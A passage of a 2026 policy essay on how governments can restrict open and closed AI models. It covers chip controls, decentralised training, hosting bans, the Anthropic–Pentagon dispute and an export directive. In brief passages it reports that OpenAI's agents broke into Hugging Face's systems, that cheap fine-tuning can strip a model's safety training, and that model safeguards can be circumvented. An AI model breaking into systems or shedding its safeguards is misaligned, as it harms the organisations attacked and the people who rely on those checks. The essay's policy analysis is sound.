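A model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and these processors usually come eight to a server, so in practice Kimi K3 would need three servers, or 24 processors. At an assumed $30,000 each, the processors would cost $720,000. Other open models fall in between. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the larger of OpenAI's two 2025 open models runs on a single 80 GB processor and the smaller in 16 GB of memory.

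A large model is much easier to store than to run. To produce each token, a computer has to read all the weights the model uses. A laptop whose memory delivers 270 GB a second can read 13.5 GB of weights twenty times a second, which produces text faster than most people read. Kimi K3 would fit on a two-terabyte portable drive, but if it used 50 billion weights at a time, the computer would have to read 25 GB for each token. With a drive that reads 7 GB a second, producing 1,000 tokens would take about an hour.

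For now, this keeps most private users from running the most capable open models. But the hardware needed for a given ability keeps shrinking. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

### Data centres and smuggled chips

Training a model takes far more hardware than using it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes large data centres as an attractive lever for governments because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. Those companies could split a training run between sites. The research group Epoch AI sketches a run spread over a dozen sites and thousands of kilometres in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* But a government could still find the company and the sites.

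Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, and China about 15 percent. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China still cannot make enough advanced chips and depends partly on foreign cloud computing. The committee complained that gaps in policy and enforcement had kept the US government from taking full advantage of these weaknesses.

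Some chips get through anyway. Gomes describes a network, which the Justice Department had broken up by December 2025, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors under false paperwork. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 processors. The largest data centres have the equivalent of 300,000, so the smuggled chips would make up less than 2 percent of one, but they could run more than 200 copies of Kimi K3. Chip controls therefore limit who can train a leading model much more than who can use one.

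Gomes proposes processors with built-in hardware that records what they run and limits large jobs that nobody has verified. Processors already in use would lack this hardware, and Gomes acknowledges that civil liberties would need protection.

Control of data centres also does little to stop people from altering a finished model. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's retraining service to undo a closed model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Someone with published weights can do the same without any company watching.

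### Training over the internet

The main way around control of data centres would be to train a model on thousands of scattered computers. The biggest obstacle is communication, because computers that train a model together have to keep combining what each has learned. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that combining their results after every step would take 5,000 years over a typical home connection, for a model with 671 billion weights.

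Developers have cut the traffic in several ways. Each computer can work alone for up to 500 steps before it shares anything, then send only rounded figures or only the largest changes. The company Pluralis splits the model between machines, so nobody needs a computer that can hold all of it. Sharing less often makes training less efficient, and Epoch AI estimates that a run with 10,000 participants might need six times as much computing as a central one.

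| Run or legal threshold | Weights | Training text, in tokens | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 5 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 8 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² |
| European "systemic risk" threshold | | | 10²⁵ |
| China's draft threshold | | | 10²⁶ |

The figure for Covenant-72B comes from the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run, and *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports results close to those of centrally trained models of similar scale, though those models were trained on different data. *Agora* (2026) describes the Pluralis run, which lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and opened to the public after its first 5,000 steps.

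In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing behind the biggest models. These runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models, and at those rates would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because organisers would have to find enough machines, and it expects no catch-up this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak. A network with as much invested in equipment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could perform 3 × 10²⁷, enough to train a leading model in 2025.

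Neither 2026 run in the table was bigger than the largest Epoch AI had already counted, so growth may have slowed. If internet runs grew twentyfold a year again, they would pass China's threshold in less than two years but would still trail the leading models. The companies that organise these runs have staff and offices, and a government could prosecute them as it did Tornado Cash's developers.

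### Stopping publication

A government can forbid developers in its territory to publish weights. This is easy to enforce but doesn't stop foreign developers. A narrower rule that only kept the weights from certain foreigners would be hard to apply. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points out that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access, and thieves and middlemen could still get copies. It recommends assessing each model's risks and restricting the most dangerous ones to vetted researchers.

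Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also want release to depend on demonstrated safety. They warn against relying on licence terms, since Chinese researchers reportedly adapted one of Meta's models for military use even though its licence prohibited this.

### A ban on hosting and business use

Once a model is public, intermediaries are the easiest target. The American government could make firms liable for hosting Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", according to a source quoted in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The list restricts what Americans send to a company, so it would probably cut off access only if cautious firms stopped using the company's models.

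A hosting ban could affect a large share of use even if downloads continued, because few businesses own the servers that a model like Kimi K3 needs. In July 2026 the technology magazine Open Source For You reported that Chinese models made up 45 to 46 percent of the business tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service that forwards customers' requests to hosted models. Even Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act against misuse.

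Congress has already used this method against TikTok. A 2024 law set fines for app stores and hosting companies that kept distributing the app, but did not penalise its users.

Businesses that run models on their own machines would be harder to police. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that a company can run a model in a data centre with no outside connection, and can retrain it on its own data until nobody can draw a line between the Chinese model and an American one. A digital fingerprint would identify an exact copy of the original model but not a retrained one, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

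Disobeying would still be risky for large companies, because they have auditors, and employees who might report them. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises them to record the source, version, fingerprint and hosting location of every model they use, and a regulator could demand those records. Congressional committees were already investigating Airbnb and the coding company Cursor over their use of Chinese AI. The sanctions on Tornado Cash cut weekly deposits by about three-quarters even though the program kept running, and a ban on business use might similarly reduce the use of models that remain available.

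To ban Chinese models, officials would first have to define what counts as one. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A broad definition would punish American companies for their own work, but narrowing it would encourage relabelling.

Meyers also asks how a ban would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own digital systems. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with AI processors, according to research that Gomes cites. Elsewhere, people often have to choose between running a small model locally and using a foreign service. Gomes's argument implies that if American hosts dropped Chinese models, some foreign customers would move to providers that Western regulators cannot supervise.

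### Whom a delay would hold back

Commey models how long restriction delays different groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as spy agencies, may be able to steal a withheld AI model, imitate it or find a foreign equivalent. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software, often cannot. In this model, each group obtains a substitute after a random delay. If a group obtains substitutes at an average rate of *λ* a year, its chance of still having none after *t* years is e^(−*λt*).

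The table uses Commey's illustrative rates and shows how much publishing the model today would raise each group's chance of having it, or an equivalent, a year from now.

| Group | Rate per year | Chance without publication | Gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic criminals | Near 0 | Near 0% | Nearly 100 points |

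In this example, publishing the weights helps petty criminals most, defenders less, and spies least. Restricting publication can therefore be worthwhile even if it barely slows a foreign state.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, followed by giving selected defenders a head start (31.3 percent), permanent control (18.3 percent) and publishing with minimal restrictions (6.8 percent). These shares are not probabilities. The share for permanent control rose to 32.3 percent when Commey widened the range of assumptions and fell to 7.7 percent with a narrower range.

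A head start helps only if defenders put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute. Commey assumes defenders need about five months on average. If adversaries need six months, roughly the lag between closed and open models, defenders would finish first only 56 percent of the time, even if the developer never published the model.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated the breach with a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, as the Atlantic Council notes. A ban on business use of such models could have made this defensive use illegal.

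### Whether weights are speech

An American developer could challenge a licensing rule under the First Amendment. The judges in *Bernstein* and *Junger* protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. Researchers likewise publish weights so that others can test and build on their work. A rule requiring government permission to publish them would resemble the one Bernstein challenged.

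But people can read source code. The court in *Junger* compared it to a musical score, which musicians can read even though most people cannot. Nobody can read weights that way. A training program sets them automatically, without anyone choosing a particular number to express anything, and even a model's developers need special tools to recover fragments of what the numbers encode. The developers could explain their ideas in a paper without releasing the weights.

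The fact that nobody can read a model's weights does not settle whether the First Amendment protects them, because nobody can read the numbers in a music file either, and recorded songs are protected. But a song is the same for every listener, and a model's output depends on what each user asks. Americans also have some right to receive foreign speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

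Even if weights are speech, *Junger* leaves the government some room to regulate what they do. Rules for models that have shown dangerous hacking ability would be easier to defend than a ban on all Chinese models. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, largely because of concern that China could collect Americans' data. That concern hardly applies to a model running on an American company's own machines, so the government would need a different justification for such a ban.

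In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The court in *Bernstein* objected to officials' nearly unlimited discretion and the lack of judicial review, and Congress could write a licensing law that avoids both faults.

### Between encryption and enrichment

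Small open models are much like encryption software, because people can copy them in minutes and use them unobserved. A government that tried to ban their private use would probably have no more success than France had with encryption in the 1990s.

Running Kimi K3 is more like mining Bitcoin, because it takes expensive machines. But a single copy is easier to hide than a mine. Three servers draw about 30 kilowatts, as much as ten electric kettles, while a commercial mine can use thousands of times more. Hidden mines survived China's ban, so a ban on large models would probably leave many private copies running.

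Training a leading model is the stage most like enriching uranium, because it needs scarce equipment on an industrial scale. Unlike enriched uranium, a model can be copied, so publishing it once can supply everyone who has the hardware to run it. A state that controls chips and data centres can limit who trains new models, but it cannot withdraw one that has already been published. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that people with published weights can use a model but cannot improve on it as a leading developer could. If publication stopped, they would fall behind but keep the abilities they already had. A ban on hosting published models would limit access to those abilities most in its first few years, before models that have them can run on hardware that people own.

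## Governments and the companies behind closed models, 2023 to 2026

Governments have more lasting power over companies that keep their models on their own servers. China was the first of the two leading AI powers to build a standing system of rules for these companies.

### China's rules for public AI services

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. About two weeks later, Baidu and several rivals opened their chatbots to the public after officials approved them. Before offering a model to the public, a company must pass a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator (Graylin and Rosenwasser, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, 2026). More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Providers are responsible for whatever their models write, and the regulator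 can fine, suspend or blacklist them.

Answers must reflect "core socialist values" and must not encourage people to overthrow the state. A technical standard issued in February 2024 turned these principles into three tests:

1. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In a sample of the model's answers, at least 90 percent must be acceptable.
2. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of those sampled.
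3. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those sampled.

The third test keeps a company from passing the second with a model that refuses to discuss politics at all.

These rules are co-option, because the state lets people use the models but influences what they read. The rules apply only to services for the public in China, so a company can run a model for its own staff there without filing it. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that China's experience refutes the American fear that reviewing models before release would let a rival take the lead. Chinese companies have kept advancing under these rules, but nobody knows how fast they would have advanced without them.

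### The two uses Anthropic refused

In the United States, the fiercest dispute was over how the government itself could use a company's model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding to.

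That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the negotiations that followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

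According to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, the Pentagon thought the restrictions were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered these uses. It also objected to a supplier having any say over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company during an operation to ask for an exception. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank sympathetic to the administration, argued that the military cannot base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential tool.

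On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and shut it out of defence work as a danger to the military. Alternatively, he might treat the company as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry, to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, including business unrelated to defence. Canadian Lawyer, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, and that the government had normally reserved the label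 for suppliers linked to adversaries such as China.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Any such veto was weak, because if Anthropic refused to sell, the Pentagon could buy a similar model from a competitor. A company with a capability that no competitor could match would have a much stronger veto. Anthropic came close to that position in April, when it announced Mythos, a model that had found flaws in every major operating system. The NSA and NASA soon began using it, according to news reports in the court record. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes government lawyers defending the label in May while other officials worked out how to adopt Mythos.

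### One judge against the label, one court for it

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. The first law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In a memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had acted illegally. Nobody disputed that once the Pentagon had a copy of Claude on its own systems, Anthropic could not see how the military used it, alter it or switch it off. In that respect the copy was like a model with published weights. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it no longer trusted the company. Lin found that this distrust rested mainly on Anthropic's public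 criticism, which the First Amendment protects. She also noted that the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), observers expected the government to appeal.

The second case, under a 2018 law on government purchasing, went to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September the judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the military considered part of the contract. Lin's finding about remote access does not resolve that concern, because a company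 can shape a model's behaviour before delivering it. But at a hearing in May, Katsas and another judge in the majority had also stressed that AI models are unpredictable (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), which is equally true of the models the Pentagon buys from Anthropic's competitors.

The courts also differed over how much to trust the government. Lin examined its reasons and found them weak. The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the label, saying it did not want to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

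Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would let the Pentagon punish companies for refusing its demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

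Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of defence work. Vincent (2026) reported in September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the department was about to finish replacing Claude on its classified systems.

### A review that companies may decline

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and computer security. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, set out how its review of new models was meant to work:

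1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and decide what score is high enough to matter.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models meet that threshold.
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely.
4. The developer then releases it to "trusted partners" chosen together with the government, before any release to the public.

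Agencies had 60 days to set up the review. Companies do not have to take part in it, and the order states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Levi and colleagues point out that a company that stays out may still find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. They compare the order to the voluntary promises on safety testing that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023.

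### When a reply counts as an export

Ten days later the government imposed a licence requirement under a different law. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos was available only to selected organisations. Officials feared that hostile users could get past Fable's safeguards.

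Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter barred all foreigners from both models, including those living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model. The Biden administration's abandoned rule on closed weights would have covered sending the weights abroad, whereas the letter also covered customers who never received them.

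Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a company to get a licence for specific exports that might reach a foreign military intelligence service. Officials can send such a letter privately, without publishing a rule or asking for public comments.

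American law already treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco studied the design of a controlled chip, her employer might need a licence. It is harder to say whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question from a customer in Toronto, an issue raised in an essay published by the Harvard Law Review. The customer receives text, while the model's weights stay on an American server. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that renting computing power to foreigners over the internet was not an export. But if a model writes a working attack on a computer system, the reply sent abroad may itself be dangerous technology. No court has ruled on the question, because the government withdrew the letter before anyone could test it.

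Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans. Graylin and Rosenwasser explain that the company could not sort customers by nationality in real time. An internet address can suggest where a customer is but does not reveal citizenship. Businesses had also built the models into their own software, and Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, warned that this software could pass along foreign employees' requests unnoticed.

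Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the danger, and that other public models could already do what had alarmed officials. It said that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told Congress that the decision followed the government's own assessment of the risk of spreading the model. S&P Global reports that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House beforehand. Without seeing the assessment, outsiders cannot tell which side was right about the danger.

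### What Anthropic promised

The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it withdrew the restrictions altogether. Fable was back the next day. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the letter lifting the controls relied on three undertakings from Anthropic:

- to look for security risks and report them to the government
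- to work with officials on how it releases current and future models
- to disclose any malicious use of Fable or Mythos

The department reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also said it would let federal authorities test new models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways around safeguards. The scale would measure how much ability a workaround gives a user, how many kinds of task it covers, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it (Quartz, 2026).

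Much of this resembled the review in Trump's order, which Anthropic could have declined but now had a strong reason to accept. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Graylin and Rosenwasser instead describe this as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic. After 12 June, the difference between a request and a restriction may not have mattered much to OpenAI.

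The directive also gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. The next day, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone in any country could download it. Sakana, a Japanese company, promoted a model as free from "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call these releases responses to the directive. Zhipu must have trained its model well before the directive, which probably affected how the company marketed GLM-5.2 more than whether it released it. Still, any foreign hospital or bank that had lost Fable overnight had learned that Washington could cut it off again.

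### Why companies are easier to bend than code

Most of these measures were co-option, and the two that began as suppression were partly ways of getting a company to agree to terms.

| Measure | Response | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's filing and content rules | Co-opt | In force, with hundreds of models filed |
| Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" | Co-opt | OpenAI and xAI accepted, Anthropic refused |
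| Supply-chain label | Suppress in defence work | Unlawful under one law, upheld under another |
| American review before release, and the request over GPT-5.6 | Co-opt | Voluntary |
| Export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Suppress, then co-opt | Withdrawn after Anthropic's undertakings |

The June directive worked within hours because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. Its executives also had to obey, since they could face up to 20 years in prison for deliberately breaking American export law. If Fable's weights had been public, no order could have recalled the copies.

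Companies also depend on people whom a government can frighten. Hegseth's ban on dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, many of them ordinary businesses that also sell to the Pentagon, was a threat much like the one two senators' letters had made to Libra's partners. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Staff are another weak point, since up to 70 percent of technical employees at the leading American AI companies were born abroad, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Some have since become citizens, but a lasting ban on foreigners would still have kept many engineers from working on their own company's best models.

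Investors add to the pressure. They valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and it had recently filed to sell shares to the public. Bove argues that open hostility with the administration could hinder the sale. A company has to tell buyers of its shares about serious risks, and Anthropic now faced the risk that the government might switch off its main product without warning.

Money can also help a company resist. Anthropic could afford to turn down a $200 million agreement and fight in two courts, and its customers and competitors' employees filed briefs on its side. It yielded on the export directive but not on the Pentagon's demand, perhaps because losing the Pentagon as a customer cost less than losing all its customers would have. The commitments it made in June also did not require it to abandon either limit it had defended in February.

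A government gains more from a company that cooperates than from one it has shut down. Anthropic can show officials a model before anyone else sees it and tell them who is misusing it. The government would get neither benefit by banning the model. American software companies offered far less when they fought export controls on encryption in the 1990s, because their programs ran on customers' computers and usually sent no information back to them.

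### Demands for stronger powers

Some companies have asked for binding rules. In an essay in June, days before the directive, Amodei endorsed compulsory testing before release, modelled on drug approval, and said the government should be able to block unsafe models. Anthropic repeated this in its 12 June statement but said the power should come from a law with clear procedures, which the Commerce Department's letter lacked.

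Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law he outlines would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry that shapes regulation for its own benefit, often by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic competes with free models and could pay for inspectors more easily than a start-up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, which is consistent with both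 sincere fear and a wish to protect the large companies' shared lead. However, the power to stop training would apply first to the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic. A better test of the charge would be whether the final rules exempt small developers and whether independent officials or the companies set the thresholds.

Some politicians on the left want much more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would pause advanced development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and outlaw both AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better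 AI. Sanders has also proposed giving the public a 50 percent stake in the leading AI companies through a national investment fund.

By early December none of these proposals had become law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but to pass a law they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Until a law passes, the American government's strongest power over a closed model remains the one it used in June, when it required a licence by private letter.

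## Rival predictions from the same record

People who know this history still disagree about what governments will do about AI. Some expect any law to fail because models can be copied, and others expect governments to crush whatever truly threatens them. A third group thinks control will pass to the companies between users and models. A fourth thinks AI will make states stronger, which would make encryption the wrong comparison. Only some of these views conflict. For example, a government could ban a model and still fail to get rid of it.

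### Copying wins

Timothy May set out his side of the argument with Phil Salin in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988). He read it aloud in September 1992 at the founding meeting of the cypherpunks, a group of programmers who wanted to defend privacy with encryption (May 1992). He predicted that people would soon trade and sign contracts online without learning each other's names, and that within ten years faster computers would make this "essentially unstoppable". He expected governments to resist and thought many of their concerns were valid, since anonymous markets would let people sell national secrets and even arrange assassinations. But he believed the technology would spread anyway and change government as printing had changed the medieval guilds.

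In March 1993 another cypherpunk, Eric Hughes, argued in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* that laws against cryptography would fail because "software can't be destroyed" and a law applies only within the borders of the country that passes it. Hughes added a condition that May had left out, which was that people would have to adopt these systems together because one person cannot have much privacy alone.

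In today's version of the argument, a model's weights are another file that nobody can take back. Truth on the Market adds a legal parallel, noting that American export rules generally do not cover software that anyone may download, and that the emergency-powers law behind many sanctions exempts "informational materials". Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

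PGP is the best case for this prediction, because it spread abroad before the government could stop it. Bitcoin counts most against it. No government has shut the network down, but May also thought such technology would transform governments' ability to tax and control trade, and people still usually swap bitcoins for dollars through a regulated exchange.

A copy of a model's weights also becomes outdated sooner than a copy of PGP. A good cipher can protect messages for decades, but a model falls behind newer ones within months.

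### States tolerate only what is harmless

The opposite view is that governments tolerated encryption because they could manage without reading every message, and that they would be less willing to tolerate AI that rivalled an army.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most specific forecast of this kind. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build AI as capable as people, and then AI far more capable. He called it "an insane proposition" that Washington would leave this to a start-up. He argued that a private company could not keep Chinese spies from stealing its AI's weights, and that a chief executive who controlled such a system might be able to overthrow the government.

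Aschenbrenner thought the companies might become defence contractors, as Boeing is, or "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture rather than be nationalised, while a few hundred researchers moved to a secure site. He expected officials to be slow and then act all at once. After Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941. In early 2020 the United States went within weeks from dismissing Covid to shutting down and spending more than a tenth of its annual income. A slow response in 2026 therefore does not refute him. But a war and a pandemic drove these reversals, so the project he expected may need a shock of similar size.

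Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In a passage quoted by Gruber (2026), he argued that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have every incentive to destroy it. In his view, if AI becomes that powerful, Anthropic must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy the company or remove its chief executive. Thompson acknowledged that current models were nowhere near that powerful.

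The journalist Nilay Patel called this a case for fascism. Gruber read it as a case against corporate rule but noted that Congress, which should be making such decisions, was absent from the dispute. Anthropic has so far kept its two limits and stayed in business, so neither of Thompson's outcomes has happened.

Two days after the June 2026 export directive, AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance* (Lambert, 2026) that the government would probably take similarly aggressive action against an open model, in "3 months or 2 years". He was more definite on 12 July, in *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026). He expected the government, within six months, to ban or indefinitely delay any open model well above the level of GLM-5.2, and thought the first would probably be Chinese.

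Four days later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which later beat GLM-5.2 in the British and American hacking tests. No general ban had followed by early December, and Lambert's six months end on 12 January 2027. He warned that a ban would be a big mistake, and also wrote that "there is no stopping the open-source ecosystem". So he expects the government to act and copying to continue anyway.

Libra is the best evidence for this second prediction. The strongest evidence against it is end-to-end encryption, which Congress left alone despite the FBI's complaints. Supporters could reply that encryption must have been harmless, since the state survived it. But that reasoning would make the prediction impossible to refute unless they named a date and an action beforehand, as Aschenbrenner and Lambert did.

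### Control moves to intermediaries

The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu answered the internet's utopians in their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?* *Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr 2007) summarises their argument. A government cannot find every user, but it can coerce the local companies that users depend on, such as internet providers, search engines and card companies. Users can get around the restrictions, but most won't bother.

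In 2000, for example, a French judge ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi goods. Yahoo said it could not do this without removing the auctions everywhere. It had assets in France that the authorities might seize, and it removed the auctions. An attempt to turn Sealand, an abandoned concrete tower in the North Sea, into a haven for companies escaping regulation failed partly because other businesses would not deal with companies based there. Goldsmith and Wu, quoted in Movius (2007), concluded that controls "need not be perfect to be effective".

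Kerr agreed that law can work online but thought they had picked favourable examples. He listed nine others, including online gambling, on which Americans spent about $6 billion a year although every state prohibited it. In his view the outcome depends on four things:

- whom the law regulates
- how many people have to obey for it to achieve its purpose
- who is ahead in the technology at the time
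- whether enforcement is affordable and politically possible

For AI, what matters most is how many people and companies must obey a restriction for it to work. Washington needs only the main cloud companies and most large firms to comply if it wants to stop American businesses from depending on Chinese models. But a single private copy of a model could defeat an effort to stop anyone from using it to build a biological weapon.

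Businesses exert some control over which models are used, even without a law. Lambert wrote in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (2025), in a passage quoted by Willison, that many companies could not use Qwen or DeepSeek, even on their own machines, because the models were Chinese. Without the training data, nobody can be sure that a model won't insert a back door into the code it writes.

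Companies have more trouble controlling their own staff. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent had evidence or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Firms that sell access to models can miss abuse too. According to Truth on the Market, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even so, a firm that sells access can see how customers sign up, pay and phrase their requests long before a regulator could.

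American regulation of Bitcoin exchanges best supports this prediction, and the strongest evidence against it is Nigeria's ban, which moved the trade to where the central bank couldn't monitor it. The contrast suggests that control through intermediaries lasts only while people have a reason to keep using them. If American cloud companies were allowed to offer Chinese models provided they checked their customers, most businesses would probably keep using those companies. A complete ban on hosting the models would give some of those businesses a reason to buy their own servers or use foreign ones.

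### AI strengthens states

Encryption and cryptocurrency mattered to governments because they helped people escape state control. Some researchers think AI will mostly strengthen that control, which would make the two technologies poor precedents for AI.

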